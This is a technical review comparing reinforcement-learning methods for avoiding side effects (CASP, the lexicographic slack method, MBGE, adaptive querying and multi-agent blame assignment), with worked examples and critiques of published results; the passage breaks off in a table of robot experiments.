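In the history-dependent version of box pushing, a trip is mildly harmful if the agent has dirtied between 1% and 25% of the rug by the end, and severely harmful above that. The original plan causes severe harm on 95% of trips and mild harm on 2%. CASP with eight nodes again finds no plan at 15% slack, but it causes no side effects at 20% and 25%. In driving, the original plan always causes severe harm, and CASP with seven nodes eliminates both kinds of harm at all three slack levels.

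The lexicographic method does severe damage on 94% to 95% of box-pushing trips in five of its six settings, and on at least 94% of driving trips in all six. In the remaining box-pushing setting, with perfect penalties and 15% slack, the published figures are 95% mild and 2% severe. These are nearly the reverse of the figures for the other settings, and more slack should not make the damage worse, so the mild and severe columns were probably switched.

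Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the lexicographic method wastes its slack and cannot mitigate non-Markovian side effects. The claim about slack is well supported. The claim about side effects is true in principle, since a penalty for single actions cannot express a threshold on a whole trip, but these experiments hardly test it. The tolerance is zero for both mild and severe damage, so a box-pushing agent must dirty less than 1% of the rug. If the rug covers 100 squares or fewer, a single dirty square breaks this limit, and the rule becomes "never push an unwrapped box over the rug", which depends on history only through whether the box has been wrapped.

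Similarly, in driving, one fast drive past pedestrians makes the whole trip severe, so a penalty on that single action is enough to describe all the labelled harm in the original plan. The 25% rule can matter only after the car stops splashing pedestrians, which the lexicographic car never did. A better test would give the lexicographic method a slack it can use and remove the pedestrians, so that the outcome depends on the number of puddles.

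Another result complicates the explanation for the missing plan at 15% slack. Srivastava and colleagues report that in box pushing the eight-node controller avoided all side effects under three pairs of looser tolerances, such as 0.1 for each category. These runs also used 15% slack, according to the thesis. But a plan that avoids all side effects within that slack also satisfies a tolerance of zero, and the solver found no plan at that tolerance. Perhaps the learned controller assigned a small probability of harm to every plan within the slack, even harmless ones, so a tolerance of zero ruled them all out. If so, the tolerance should be slightly above zero whenever the controller is learned.

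### Why the same method worked in 2022

In the experiments of Saisubramanian and colleagues, lexicographic agents that had learned from random queries or corrections greatly reduced side effects in both domains. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein are authors of both papers, and the later one blames the slack rule for its results without explaining why the earlier agents escaped the problem. The two sets of experiments differ in several ways:

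| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Slack | Estimated, usually up to 15% of task cost | 15%, 20% or 25% of task cost |
| Ways to protect the rug | Go around it | Go around it or wrap the box |
| Solver | Lexicographic version of LAO*, a search algorithm | APOPT, a general optimiser |
| Measure of harm | Average penalty | Share of trips with a side effect |
| Number of trials | 100 | 10,000 |

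The wrap action can't explain the conflict, because the results also conflict in driving, which has no such action. The amounts of slack are similar, and if anything, the 2023 agents had more.

A discount factor of 0.95 still gives each decision far too small an allowance for the car to slow down, although it is five times the allowance at 0.99. Driving slowly costs 1 more than driving fast in the same direction, so the rule permits it only if $(1-\gamma)\delta \ge 1$. At 0.95, this requires a slack of at least 20, which is the cost of driving fast forever. Any trip that reaches the goal at full speed costs less than 20, so a slack of 15% of that cost is less than 3 and gives an allowance below 0.15. The same argument works for every discount factor, because the slack would have to be at least $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the fastest trip always costs less than that. Under the printed rule, no slack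 below 100% of the task cost ever lets the car slow down, in 2022 or in 2023.

Longer routes don't help either. On an open 15 × 15 grid without slips, the goal is at most 28 moves away, and even wasting one step, such as by driving into the edge, loses at least $0.95^{28} \approx 0.24$. The planner would therefore remove every action that isn't optimal for the task. An open grid has many equally fast routes, though, so a strict planner could still reduce the harm somewhat by picking the one with the fewest puddles.

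But choosing among equally fast routes uses no slack. Saisubramanian and colleagues found that side effects tended to decrease as they raised the slack from 40% to 100% of the estimate. Under the printed rule, on such a grid, this increase would not have made a single additional action available. (Random slips or obstacles could create actions with smaller losses, but not slow driving, which always loses at least 1.)

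The most likely explanation is that the 2022 planner did not apply the rule as printed, though this is an inference. The paper gives the formula $\eta = (1-\gamma)\delta$ in its background section and refers to Wray and colleagues for details. In describing the experiments, it names the solver and the method for estimating the slack, but does not state the allowance per decision. Wray and colleagues note that their bound can be relaxed in practice. One simple way would be to let each decision lose as much as the whole slack.

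That version of the rule would fit the 2022 results. With an estimated slack of about 2, a car that has to cross two puddles could drive slowly anywhere, but would do so only at the puddles, because slowing down elsewhere prevents no harm. With 40% of the slack it could not slow down at all, and with 50% or more it would slow down at both puddles. Averaged over five grids with different estimates, these jumps would look like a gradual decrease. But a rule this loose gives up the guarantee on the total loss.

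The choice of solver should matter little, since two solvers that apply the same rule exactly should find plans with the same value, but the measure of harm could matter more. A car that splashes pedestrians at one puddle instead of five has an 80% lower average penalty, but the share of its trips with a side effect is still 100%. The 2023 measure could therefore miss a real improvement, in particular one from choosing among equally fast routes. It would still show the improvement from full use of the slack, because a car that slows down at every puddle has no trips with side effects.

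The public code linked from Srivastava's thesis accompanies the 2023 work, so it could at most show how the later experiments divided the slack. Settling the question would require running the 2022 planner on one driving grid, first with the printed allowance and then with the full slack at each decision.

### Keeping the priority without dividing the slack

The 2023 comparison omits the exact version of the lexicographic method, which limits only the total loss on the task. Miura and colleagues credit this version to a 2015 paper by Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein, which also showed how badly the version that divides the slack can perform. That weakness was known seven years before the 2022 experiments, and Srivastava and colleagues cite the 2015 paper for it.

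The missing version might have matched CASP on the Markovian driving test. With the true penalties and a slack of 15%, it would minimise splashes subject to the same limit on total task cost, and judging by CASP's results, almost no splashes are necessary within that limit. It would also return a plan where CASP returned none. In the box-pushing example with a task cost of 30, each wrapping adds 4.7, so the slack of 4.5 allows wrapping on 96% of trips. An agent that minimises side effects would wrap the box on those trips and dirty the rug on the other 4%, provided its state records the wrapping. Miura and colleagues count this as an advantage of ranking objectives over constraining them.

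The drawback is the amount of computation. A linear program has an unknown for every combination of state and action, and CASP multiplies the number of unknowns by the number of nodes. The driving grid, with eight possible moves and seven nodes, needs about 25,000 unknowns. Box pushing needs many more, because its state includes the positions of both the box and the agent. Wray and colleagues defended the divided slack on these grounds. They granted that constrained MDPs may be the more general model, but pointed out that their own method needs only a small change to ordinary value iteration, which updates one state at a time. Miura and colleagues later reduced the computation needed for the undivided slack with a search that starts from the initial state and leaves out much of the state space.

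## Classifier gradients compared with the lexicographic method

The lexicographic planner and CASP compute a number for every combination of state and action, so they can handle continuous states only if the designer first divides those states into cells. Low and colleagues instead train a neural network as the policy. Their method, model-based gradient estimation (MBGE), fits a classifier to labelled examples of side effects, then changes the policy in the direction that lowers the predicted harm. They compared MBGE with the lexicographic method on the box-pushing and driving grids, using Markovian side effects, and concluded that it is better than the previous best approach.

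### Limiting how often harm occurs

For a trip $\tau$, the classifier outputs a probability $\hat{C}_i(\tau)$ for each category $i$, such as mild, severe or harmless. When harm depends on the whole trip, the classifier is a recurrent neural network, which processes the states and actions in order and keeps a running summary of them. The summary has the same function as the nodes of CASP's controller, but it consists of many continuous numbers, and the network takes the agent's full state as input instead of a few true-or-false statements. The designer doesn't have to choose those statements, but can't easily inspect what the network has learned. Srivastava considers the controller's readability an advantage over such networks.

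The agent then solves

$$\max_\theta J_R(\pi_\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\bigl[\hat{C}_i(\tau)\bigr] \le d_i \ \text{ for each harmful category } i.$$

The limit $d_i$ is the largest acceptable share of trips with a side effect of category $i$. Suppose the classifier assigns four trips severe-harm probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0. The estimated share is their mean, 0.25. This exceeds a limit of 0.05, so the Lagrange multiplier for severe harm rises.

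Labelling trips by category spares people from choosing numerical penalties when the agent can avoid all harm, because every limit can be zero. If harm is unavoidable, the designer has to decide, for example, whether to accept mild harm on 30% of trips to keep severe harm below 10%, which is close to the judgement labelling was meant to spare people.

To improve the policy, MBGE needs the gradients of the reward and of the predicted harm with respect to the network's weights $\theta$. It gets the reward gradient from PPO. The harm gradient is harder to compute because the output of a recurrent classifier is not a sum of per-step costs.

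### The score-function gradient

One estimator uses only the classifier's outputs:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat{C}_i(\tau)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\hat{C}_i(\tau) - d_i\bigr) \sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_t, a_t)\Bigr].$$

The agent runs its policy and scores each trip. The update makes every action on a trip less likely if the score is above the limit and more likely if it is below. Low and colleagues call the estimator model-free because it requires no knowledge of how the environment works.

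Its weakness is noisy gradient estimates. Suppose an agent chooses a single steering angle $a = \theta + \epsilon$ in degrees, where $\epsilon$ is random with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent currently aims for $\theta = 0$, and the classifier's output is about $0.5 + 0.1a$, so the true gradient is 0.1. With a limit of 0, the estimate from one trial is $(0.5 + 0.1\epsilon)\,\epsilon$. This averages 0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.52, about five times the true gradient. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gradient takes about 2,700 trials.

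Subtracting $d_i$ leaves the average unchanged and can reduce the noise, but it helps most when $d_i$ is close to the typical output. Subtracting 0.5 here would reduce the number of trials to 200. A safety limit is usually near 0, so subtracting it removes little noise while the agent is still causing a lot of harm.

Longer trips make this worse. Suppose a car drives fast for 20 steps and splashes a pedestrian on the seventh, and the classifier scores the trip 0.95. The update discourages all 20 actions equally, including the 19 harmless ones. Over enough trips the errors cancel, because the harmless actions also occur on harmless trips. With a small batch, though, the policy may learn to avoid them. Low and colleagues call this over-correction and note that classification errors add more noise.

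### The pathwise gradient and the reparameterisation trick

MBGE estimates how the classifier's output would change if each action were slightly different. In the steering example, the derivative of $0.5 + 0.1(\theta + \epsilon)$ with respect to $\theta$ is 0.1 for any $\epsilon$, so a single trial gives the correct gradient. Real classifiers are not linear, but the MBGE estimate is usually still much less noisy than the score-function estimate.

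The calculation requires the whole trip to be a smooth function of the weights, although both the policy and the environment involve chance. The reparameterisation trick separates the chance from everything the agent can influence. If the next state follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the simulator computes it as

$$s_{t+1} = \mu(s_t, a_t) + \sigma(s_t, a_t)\,\xi_{t+1},$$

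where it draws $\xi_{t+1}$ from a standard bell curve that doesn't depend on the policy. Suppose a robot tries to move 1 metre, its movements have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the draw is −0.5. It moves 0.95 metres. With the same draw, an attempt to move 1.2 metres would have taken it 1.15. Holding the draw fixed shows the effect of the action without any noise.

On a grid, the car chooses between separate actions, which needs a different formula. Suppose it drives fast with probability 0.7 and slowly with probability 0.3. The algorithm takes the logarithms of these probabilities, −0.36 and −1.20, adds a separate random draw from a Gumbel distribution to each, and picks the action with the larger sum. This selects each action with exactly its original probability. If the draws are 0.2 and 1.5, the sums are −0.16 and 0.30, so the car drives slowly.

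The choice jumps from one action to the other, so it has no useful derivative. The algorithm therefore also computes a softmax, which turns the two sums into shares that change smoothly, here 0.39 for fast and 0.61 for slow. It usually executes the slow action but calculates the gradient as if the car had chosen the 39–61 mixture. The gradient on grids is therefore an approximation, unlike the gradient in the steering example.

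Once the draws are fixed, the chain rule gives the effect of the weights on the classifier's output:

$$\frac{d\hat{C}_i}{d\theta} = \sum_{t} \left( \frac{\partial \hat{C}_i}{\partial a_t}\frac{d a_t}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial \hat{C}_i}{\partial s_t}\frac{d s_t}{d\theta} \right).$$

Each state depends on earlier actions through the transition model, so the classifier's gradient can be used to change an action that causes harm several steps later. Suppose a robot moves along a line and each action adds to its position. If the classifier responds only to the position after the third move, the update changes the first three moves but not the later ones. In the splashing example, driving slowly instead of fast might lower the classifier's output from 0.95 to 0.02 at the puddle but would not change it on a dry street, so the update mainly affects the decision at the puddle.

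MBGE requires a known, differentiable transition model. The lexicographic planner also needs the transition probabilities, so MBGE has no information advantage on the grids, but the planner does not need to differentiate them.

The classifier's gradient can also give hardly any guidance to an agent whose trips are almost certainly harmful. For an output probability $p$, the gradient is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.0001 at $p = 0.9999$. Low and colleagues recommend dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and makes its predictions less extreme. They also start the multiplier above zero, at 1 in their experiments, to keep the policy from settling into harmful behaviour before the constraint has any weight.

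### Results on the two grids

For the grid experiments, Low and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that classifies a single state and action. The agent had to keep the sum of predicted side effects over a trip at zero. This was possible in principle because every instance had a harmless solution. Both methods learned from random queries. MBGE used about 1,700 labels for box pushing and 3,500 for driving. The lexicographic results, listed as Markov-HA-S in the paper, are averages over agents trained with 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 7,000 labels for box pushing, and with 4,000, 6,000 and 7,000 for driving.

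The table shows averages and standard deviations over five instances of each task. Mild side effects have the usual penalty of 5, and severe ones 10. The model-free Lagrangian agent uses the same classifier as MBGE but treats its output as an ordinary cost.

| Method | Box pushing, reward | Box pushing, side effects | Driving, reward | Driving, side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | −30.43 ± 2.29 | 0.76 ± 3.40 | −26.59 ± 0.46 | 8.24 ± 8.75 |
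| Model-free Lagrangian | −28.29 ± 1.92 | 59.00 ± 10.95 | −28.10 ± 0.98 | 5.10 ± 7.46 |
| MBGE | −26.80 ± 0.89 | 0.30 ± 0.72 | −25.78 ± 1.01 | 2.97 ± 6.61 |

MBGE has the highest reward and the lowest average penalty on both tasks. The penalties are easier to interpret as numbers of events. If the totals are undiscounted, an average penalty of 0.30 equals one mild event in about 17 runs. The next table converts each average into events per 100 runs, assuming either that all events are mild or that all are severe.

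| Method | Box pushing, if mild | Box pushing, if severe | Driving, if mild | Driving, if severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | 15 | 8 | 165 | 82 |
| Model-free Lagrangian | 1,180 | 590 | 102 | 51 |
| MBGE | 6 | 3 | 59 | 30 |

MBGE and the lexicographic method both come close to avoiding harm on box pushing, but neither does on driving. MBGE's driving average, which Low and colleagues describe as very small, amounts to a severe splash in three runs out of ten, even though the car could avoid every splash by slowing down.

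In one training run, the MBGE agent does no damage for the first 200 of 1,000 rounds because it hasn't discovered that moving the box earns a higher reward. It then starts pushing the box over the harmful surfaces, and the multiplier rises. After about round 500, the agent earns more reward and does less damage. All this damage can be confined to simulation, since MBGE already has a model of the environment.

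### What went wrong in the model-free agent

The model-free agent's penalty of 59.00 on box pushing is equivalent to about six severe events per run. MBGE found policies that earn more reward and do far less damage, so they would have scored higher whatever weight the agent gave to harm. The agent's penalty is therefore due to its failure to find such policies, not to a badly chosen trade-off between reward and harm.

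Low and colleagues attribute the failure to over-correction. The agent can damage the floor only while pushing the box, but the score-function gradient also penalises the moves that led up to picking it up.

A stronger model-free agent would avoid part of this problem. With Markovian harm, the classifier gives a cost for every step, so the algorithm can judge each action by only the costs that follow it. It can also train a second value network to predict future cost, as the Lagrangian version of PPO usually does, but the published settings list only one value network. The result of 59.00 is therefore weak evidence against model-free Lagrangian methods in general. The same agent also had a lower average penalty than the lexicographic method on the driving task.

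### How strong the claim of superiority is

The spreads in the table are large compared with most of the differences. How much this matters depends on how many independent results each average contains. Low and colleagues used five instances and five training runs, which suggests between five and 25 results for MBGE. The table below gives the standard error of each difference between MBGE and the lexicographic method for five and for 25 results, assuming both methods have the same number. As a rough rule, a difference is statistically significant if it is more than twice its standard error.

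| Measure | MBGE's advantage | Standard error, 5 results | Standard error, 25 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing, side effects | 0.46 | 1.55 | 0.70 |
| Box pushing, reward | 3.63 | 1.10 | 0.49 |
| Driving, side effects | 5.27 | 4.90 | 2.19 |
| Driving, reward | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

The difference in side effects on box pushing could easily be due to chance. With spreads this large, a difference of 0.46 would be significant only with about 230 independent results per method. On driving, MBGE's advantage would be significant with 25 independent results but not with five, and runs on the same grid are not fully independent. MBGE's clearest advantage is its higher reward on box pushing.

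Comparing the methods on each grid separately could be more conclusive. If the spreads arise mostly because some grids are harder than others, MBGE might win on every grid. The published table combines the results from all five grids, so readers can't check this.

On driving, few runs may also have had a penalty close to the average. All three averages are consistent with a pattern in which an agent either avoids harm completely or fails with a penalty of about 17. The lexicographic method would then fail in 47% of runs, the model-free agent in 32% and MBGE in 17%. Many other patterns fit the same numbers, but MBGE's average of 2.97 with a standard deviation of 6.61 means that a few bad results account for most of its penalty.

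The published spreads for the two methods may not measure the same thing. A single trip with any side effect has a penalty of at least 5, so if MBGE's average of 0.30 came from single trips, their standard deviation would be at least 1.19. The published 0.72 must therefore describe variation between averages of many trips. The lexicographic method's 3.40 could describe variation between single trips or between averages. Low and colleagues' contrast between MBGE's low variance and the lexicographic method's much higher variance is valid only if they calculated both in the same way.

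Low and colleagues also averaged the lexicographic results over several label budgets so that an unlucky result at one budget would not distort the comparison. However, a user with 7,000 labels would train on all of them. If the agent with 2,000 labels had a penalty of 3.04 on box pushing and the three agents with 4,000 or more had none, the average would be exactly 0.76. Separate figures for each budget would show whether this happened. In MBGE's favour, it used fewer labels than even the smallest lexicographic budget.

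Low and colleagues also ran the comparison themselves, and no other group appears to have repeated it. They list greater scalability among MBGE's strengths, but tests on 15 × 15 grids can't demonstrate it, because a planner that stores a value for each state handles grids of that size easily.

### Why the lexicographic method scored lower

MBGE, a neural network trained on samples, earned more reward than the lexicographic planner, even though the planner starts from the best possible plan for the task. The slack probably explains this. After removing the actions that lose too much reward, the planner minimises only the predicted penalty, so it may choose the slower of two harmless plans. MBGE, by contrast, maximises reward among the policies that satisfy its constraint. A third planning stage that optimises the task again among the least harmful plans would remove the planner's disadvantage.

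The printed rule for dividing slack would have left this planner almost no actions that slow the task down, so its reward on box pushing would have been at least as high as MBGE's. Its reward was 3.63 lower, or about 14%, so the planner must have taken slower actions. If Low and colleagues ran the same code, this also supports the inference that the lexicographic planner of 2022 used a looser rule than the printed one.

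The result also conflicts with the CASP comparison from the same year, in which the lexicographic method caused side effects on about 97% of box-pushing trips. In the MBGE paper, the method's average penalty is 0.76, and since each harmful trip adds at least 5, at most about 15% of trips can have been harmful. Akshat Kumar co-wrote the MBGE paper and, according to Srivastava, also helped to develop CASP, yet neither paper explains the difference. Anyone who cites the lexicographic method's failure against CASP as proof that it can't handle Markovian harm must also account for its much better result in the MBGE paper.

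This comparison also omits the exact version of the lexicographic method, which doesn't divide the slack. That version would do at least as well as MBGE on side effects if its penalties were accurate and it had enough slack to permit MBGE's policy. The labels should have been enough for accurate penalties, so the grids mainly compare two ways of optimising against nearly the same information.

### Continuous tasks

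The case for MBGE is stronger on problems where the lexicographic planner can't run without modification. Low and colleagues tested it on two tasks with continuous states and harm that depends on history. In navigation, an agent crosses a plane with a dirty zone between start and goal, and a trip is harmless if the agent spends fewer than two steps in the zone. In heating control, the original reward encourages keeping rooms near 21.75°C, but one room contains servers, and a trip is harmful if that room stays above 21°C for two or more steps in a row. The target in both tasks was 95% harmless trips. PPO, which ignored side effects, almost always caused them. MBGE almost always met the target in navigation, and most of its runs converged to safe policies in heating control. The model-free version never met the target in navigation and failed to converge in any heating run. Each method had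 five training runs, and the classifier for each task was trained on nearly 200,000 labelled trips. CASP's controllers needed at most 300 training trips, though for simpler grids and with lower accuracy.

Low and colleagues also report that MBGE satisfies constraints on non-Markovian harm better than the lexicographic method on the grids. They refer to a supplement for this experiment, but the supplement attached to the paper contains only settings and another training curve for heating control. The claim is plausible because the lexicographic method assigns penalties to single actions, but the supplement has no numbers to support it.

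### Later work

As of October 2026, no published paper appears to compare MBGE with CASP, and no later paper appears to run either method on the box-pushing or driving grids. The groups behind the two methods now work on other problems. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) cites the CASP paper and tests a method for avoidable and unavoidable side effects on four simulated domains, but it is about how an agent should ask for feedback.

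Low, first author on the MBGE paper, later turned to environments whose dynamics the agent doesn't know. *From sparse feedback to sequential decision-making* (Low, 2025) presents learning constraints under known dynamics as a stage before learning them in unknown environments. The later methods are relevant to the 2023 comparison because they solve the problem of blame in a different way, which makes model-free learning work.

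Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, train a recurrent network that scores each step of a trip and adds up the scores to get its prediction for the whole trip. A model-free agent can then learn which steps are dangerous instead of discouraging the whole trip. The agent also sees the network's running summary, so it can act more carefully after a risky start. In simulated walking and driving tasks with a target of 90% safe trips, the agent learned to satisfy history-dependent constraints while earning a good reward. Low and Kumar compared it with an agent without constraints and two simplified versions of their own agent. They justify this choice by saying that existing safe reinforcement learning algorithms can't handle unknown non-Markovian constraints. MBGE and CASP address such constraints, but they assume a known model of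 the environment.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) goes further and learns from labels that only accept or reject a trip. Its network predicts the probability that the trip is still acceptable after each step. A step that halves this probability has a cost of $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$, and a step that leaves it unchanged has a cost of 0. The algorithm passes these costs to the Lagrangian version of PPO with a limit of $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.11$, which corresponds to a target of 90% acceptable trips. On one task where a car drives in a circle, the agent ended with a true cost of 11.3 against a hidden limit of 25, after about 4,000 labelled trips. A simpler method with 12,000 labels exceeded the limit, with a cost of 28.2. The evaluation covers 12 continuous tasks and compares TraCeS with methods that are given the cost, the limit or neither, but not with MBGE.

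These results make the model-free agent's 59.00 look more like the failure of one particular estimator. But they can't be combined with the other existing numbers to choose between MBGE, CASP and the lexicographic method, because MBGE's results are average penalties, while CASP's are shares of trips with any side effect. CASP's box-pushing task also lets the agent wrap the box, and CASP, unlike MBGE, limits the loss of reward. Public code exists for MBGE and CASP, so a direct test would mainly require running them on the same grids and recording both measures of harm.

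## Per-step penalties for robots and language-model agents

CASP and MBGE do not assume that harm can be attributed to a single action. Other recent work still makes this assumption, but in new settings where a robot chooses how to ask people about harm, a team of robots shares one penalty, or a language model works at a command line.

### Choosing where to ask

In the 2022 experiments of Saisubramanian and colleagues, an agent learned its penalties from one kind of feedback at a time, and most kinds distorted the penalty, each in a different way. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* lets the agent combine several kinds of feedback. The agent can ask a person for approval, corrections or demonstrations. It can also ask the person to choose the safer of two actions, or to say how severe the harm is when disapproving or correcting. For each feedback format $f$, the agent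 starts with the probability $\psi(f)$ that the person will answer and the effort $C(f)$ an answer takes.

The agent works in rounds. It first sorts the states into clusters with similar features, and in the first round it divides its questions equally among them. After that, each cluster's share is proportional to its information gain:

$$IG(k) = \frac{1}{|\Omega_k|}\sum_{s \in \Omega_k} D_{KL}\bigl(p^t \,\|\, q^{t-1}\bigr).$$

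Here $\Omega_k$ contains the states in cluster $k$ that the agent asked about in the previous round, $p^t$ is all the feedback so far, and $q^{t-1}$ is what the agent's model predicted before the latest answers. The older prediction is useful because it shows where the model was wrong, which retraining on the answers may hide.

Suppose a robot crossing a city can ask about ten states, and the information gain was 0.2 for concrete, 0.6 for grass and 1.2 for grass with puddles. It then divides its questions in the same proportions, asking about one concrete square, three grass squares and six grass squares with puddles. Every cluster gets at least one question, so the robot can still find out if it was wrong about concrete.

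The feedback and the predictions are severity labels (0 for none, 1 for mild, 2 for severe), so an implementation has to turn them into probabilities before it can apply the formula. Otherwise, the divergence is infinite if the model predicted 0 and the person reports 2. With probabilities, when the person reports severe harm, the divergence is $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$ if the model gave that label a probability of 5%, and 0.22 if it gave 80%.

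### Choosing how to ask

In the 2024 version, the agent picks the format with the highest value of

$$\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\, C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f + \epsilon}},$$

where $t$ is the round, $n_f$ is how often the agent has received format $f$ and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The second term favours formats the agent has rarely tried. $V_f$ is the average divergence between the feedback and the model's predictions after it has trained on that feedback.

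Suppose that by round 10 the agent has received eight answers to approval questions and one correction. The person answers approval questions 90% of the time at an effort of 1, and $V_f$ for approval is 0.5, so approval scores $1.8 + 0.54 = 2.34$. The person gives corrections half the time at an effort of 2, and $V_f$ for corrections is 0.25, so corrections score $1 + 1.52 = 2.52$. The agent therefore asks for corrections.

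If $V_f$ for corrections had been 0.5 as well, they would have scored 2.02 and lost. This is odd, because the paper calls $V_f$ the information gain of the format and describes the method as maximising it, but a larger $V_f$ lowers the score. The printed rule prefers formats whose answers the model has already managed to learn. That is a sensible preference, though a different one. (The algorithm also sets every $V_f$ to 0 at the start, which makes the first term undefined until the agent has tried the format.)

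A revised version of *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, published in a journal in February 2026, gives an example of how feedback formats combine. A state has four possible actions. The agent asks for approval with severity, the person says the third action does mild harm, and the agent records $[0,0,1,0]$. With so little data, its model still predicts $[0,0,0,0]$. In the next round, the agent asks for plain approval in a similar state, and the person rejects the first action. The answer doesn't include a severity, so the agent records severe harm, $[2,0,0,0]$. After training on both answers, the model predicts $[2,0,1,0]$, which combines them. This prediction also keeps the bias of strict approval, since the first action may be only mildly harmful.

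### Simulated feedback and real people

The 2024 experiments cover four simulated domains. The table shows the average task cost, excluding penalties, for four agents: one that ignores side effects, one that uses an earlier method called reward inference, one that uses adaptive querying, and one that knows every penalty.

| Domain | Side effect | Avoidable | Ignores harm | Reward inference | Adaptive querying | Knows penalties |
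|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City navigation | Crossing grass, worse with puddles | No | 36.1 | 40.1 | 49.2 | 51.4 |
| Vase | Breaking a vase, worse on a hard floor | No | 36.0 | 37.4 | 63.0 | 54.5 |
| Push | Pushing an unwrapped box over a hazard | Yes | 39.8 | 42.2 | 46.2 | 44.6 |
| Atari Freeway | Being hit by a car | Yes | 61,661 | 71,717 | 1,727 | 3,760 |

Reward inference also chooses formats by information gain, but relies on an estimate of how rationally the person answers. Of three other baselines, one always picks the format that takes the least effort, one always picks the format most likely to get an answer, and one chooses the states at random. In every domain, adaptive querying caused about as much harm as the best of these baselines, or less.

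*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* concludes that its method reduces side effects without substantially affecting the task. This is hard to reconcile with the results in the vase domain, where the cost of trips is 75% higher than for the agent that ignores harm, and also higher than for the agent that knows all the penalties. The agents add the penalty to the task cost with a weight of 1, which puts no limit on the delay. The lexicographic method with a properly enforced slack of 25% would have ruled out such a plan. In Freeway, by contrast, avoiding cars is also the fastest way across, because a collision knocks the player's chicken back.

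In the navigation and vase domains, the features allow only three kinds of square, and the agent uses three clusters. Finding the critical states amounts to deciding how many questions to ask about each kind, so the choice of states is less impressive than the formula suggests.

Tests with fixed formats give stronger support for switching between formats. Corrections alone needed the fewest answers but require constant supervision. Demonstrations worked much better when combined with corrections. It was best to start with demonstrations in the push domain and with corrections in the vase domain, which a designer could hardly know in advance.

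The push domain also fixes a possible flaw in the box-pushing task that Srivastava and colleagues used to test CASP, whose published state did not record whether the box was wrapped. The push domain's state includes this information, so the harm depends only on the current state and action.

All of this feedback was simulated or came from a dataset of people playing Atari games. The journal version adds tests with people who interact with the agent. Twelve took part in a pilot study on a simulated grid, and 30 taught a Kinova robot arm to carry a block to a bin. Hitting a cardboard box on the way was a mild side effect, and hitting a glass bowl was a severe one. The system learned each person's preferences among feedback formats before it started asking about harm. The journal version reports that adaptive querying sped up learning with the physical robot. Testing with people, who can tire,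 is a real advance on a simulated oracle, although the method still assumes that every answer is immediate and accurate.

The Markov assumption comes from defining a side effect as an immediate effect of an action. This definition is taken from the earlier papers, and nobody argues for the assumption. The questions let users approve or reject only one movement at a time, so a person who dislikes how often the arm brushes against a box has no way to say so.

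### Dividing the blame between robots

In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) study robots that do little or no harm alone but cause side effects together. In their example, several warehouse robots block a narrow corridor for people by carrying large shelves through it at the same time. A central monitor has access to the penalty $R_N(s)$ for each joint state $s$, which describes all the robots at once, but the robots plan separately, so each needs its own penalty.

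Their algorithm, RECON, divides the joint penalty by looking at what each robot could have changed. It considers states in which one robot differs in a feature that matters for the harm, such as the size of its shelf, while everything else stays the same, including where the robots are. The blame for robot $i$ is

$$B_i(s) = \frac{b_i(s)}{\sum_j b_j(s)}\, R_N(s), \qquad b_i(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl(R_N^* + \epsilon + R_N(s) - \min_{s'} R_N(s')\Bigr),$$

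where $s'$ runs over the alternatives for robot $i$ that are reachable from the start, $R_N^*$ is the largest possible joint penalty and $\epsilon$ is tiny.

Suppose two robots, A and B, are in the corridor, each with a large or a small shelf. The joint penalty is 10 if both shelves are large, 6 if only one is, and 2 if neither is.

| A's shelf | B's shelf | Joint penalty | Penalty if A switched | Penalty if B switched | Blame for A | Blame for B |
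|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 10 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Large | Small | 6 | 2 | 10 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Small | Small | 2 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, $b_A = \frac{1}{2}(10 + 6 - 2) = 7$ and $b_B = \frac{1}{2}(10 + 6 - 10) = 3$, so A gets 70% of the blame. Without the rescaling, A's penalty would be $6 - 2 = 4$ and B's would be $6 - 10 = -4$. B would earn a bonus for helping to block a corridor, and the two penalties would add up to 0 instead of 6.

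Each robot then plans with the lexicographic method, using its blame as the penalty. This step loses information because, in the warehouse experiments, a robot's state records its own shelf but not the other robots'. When A carries a large shelf through the corridor, its blame is 5 or 4.2 depending on B, but A's penalty function can assign only one number. The harm is Markovian in the joint state but not in the state A uses for planning. A and B may also both take a detour when one detour would have cleared the corridor.

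Another problem is that the blame describes the robots' original plans, and robots that change their plans can get in each other's way somewhere else. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore also train a model to predict blame in new situations. One version learns only from the original plans, and another also learns from the alternatives.

The simulations compared RECON with three baselines. Naive robots ignore side effects. Difference-reward robots are penalised by the raw difference between the joint penalty and what it would have been if they had acted otherwise. Considerate robots weigh their own task against the harm to others, a method adapted from *Be Considerate*. The settings were underwater robots carrying chemical samples past coral, cooks and cleaners sharing a kitchen, and a warehouse. Only half of the robots changed their plans, starting with those assigned the most blame. RECON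 and its variants consistently had lower penalties than the baselines but required more computation. With 100 robots in the kitchen, RECON took 205 minutes, compared with 174 for difference rewards and 121 for considerate robots.

Two TurtleBots, small wheeled robots, then ran a delivery task on a real floor. The table shows how often they were in states with side effects. The floor plan made some of these states unavoidable.

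| Method | States with side effects |
|---|---|
| Naive | 40.33% ± 5.42 |
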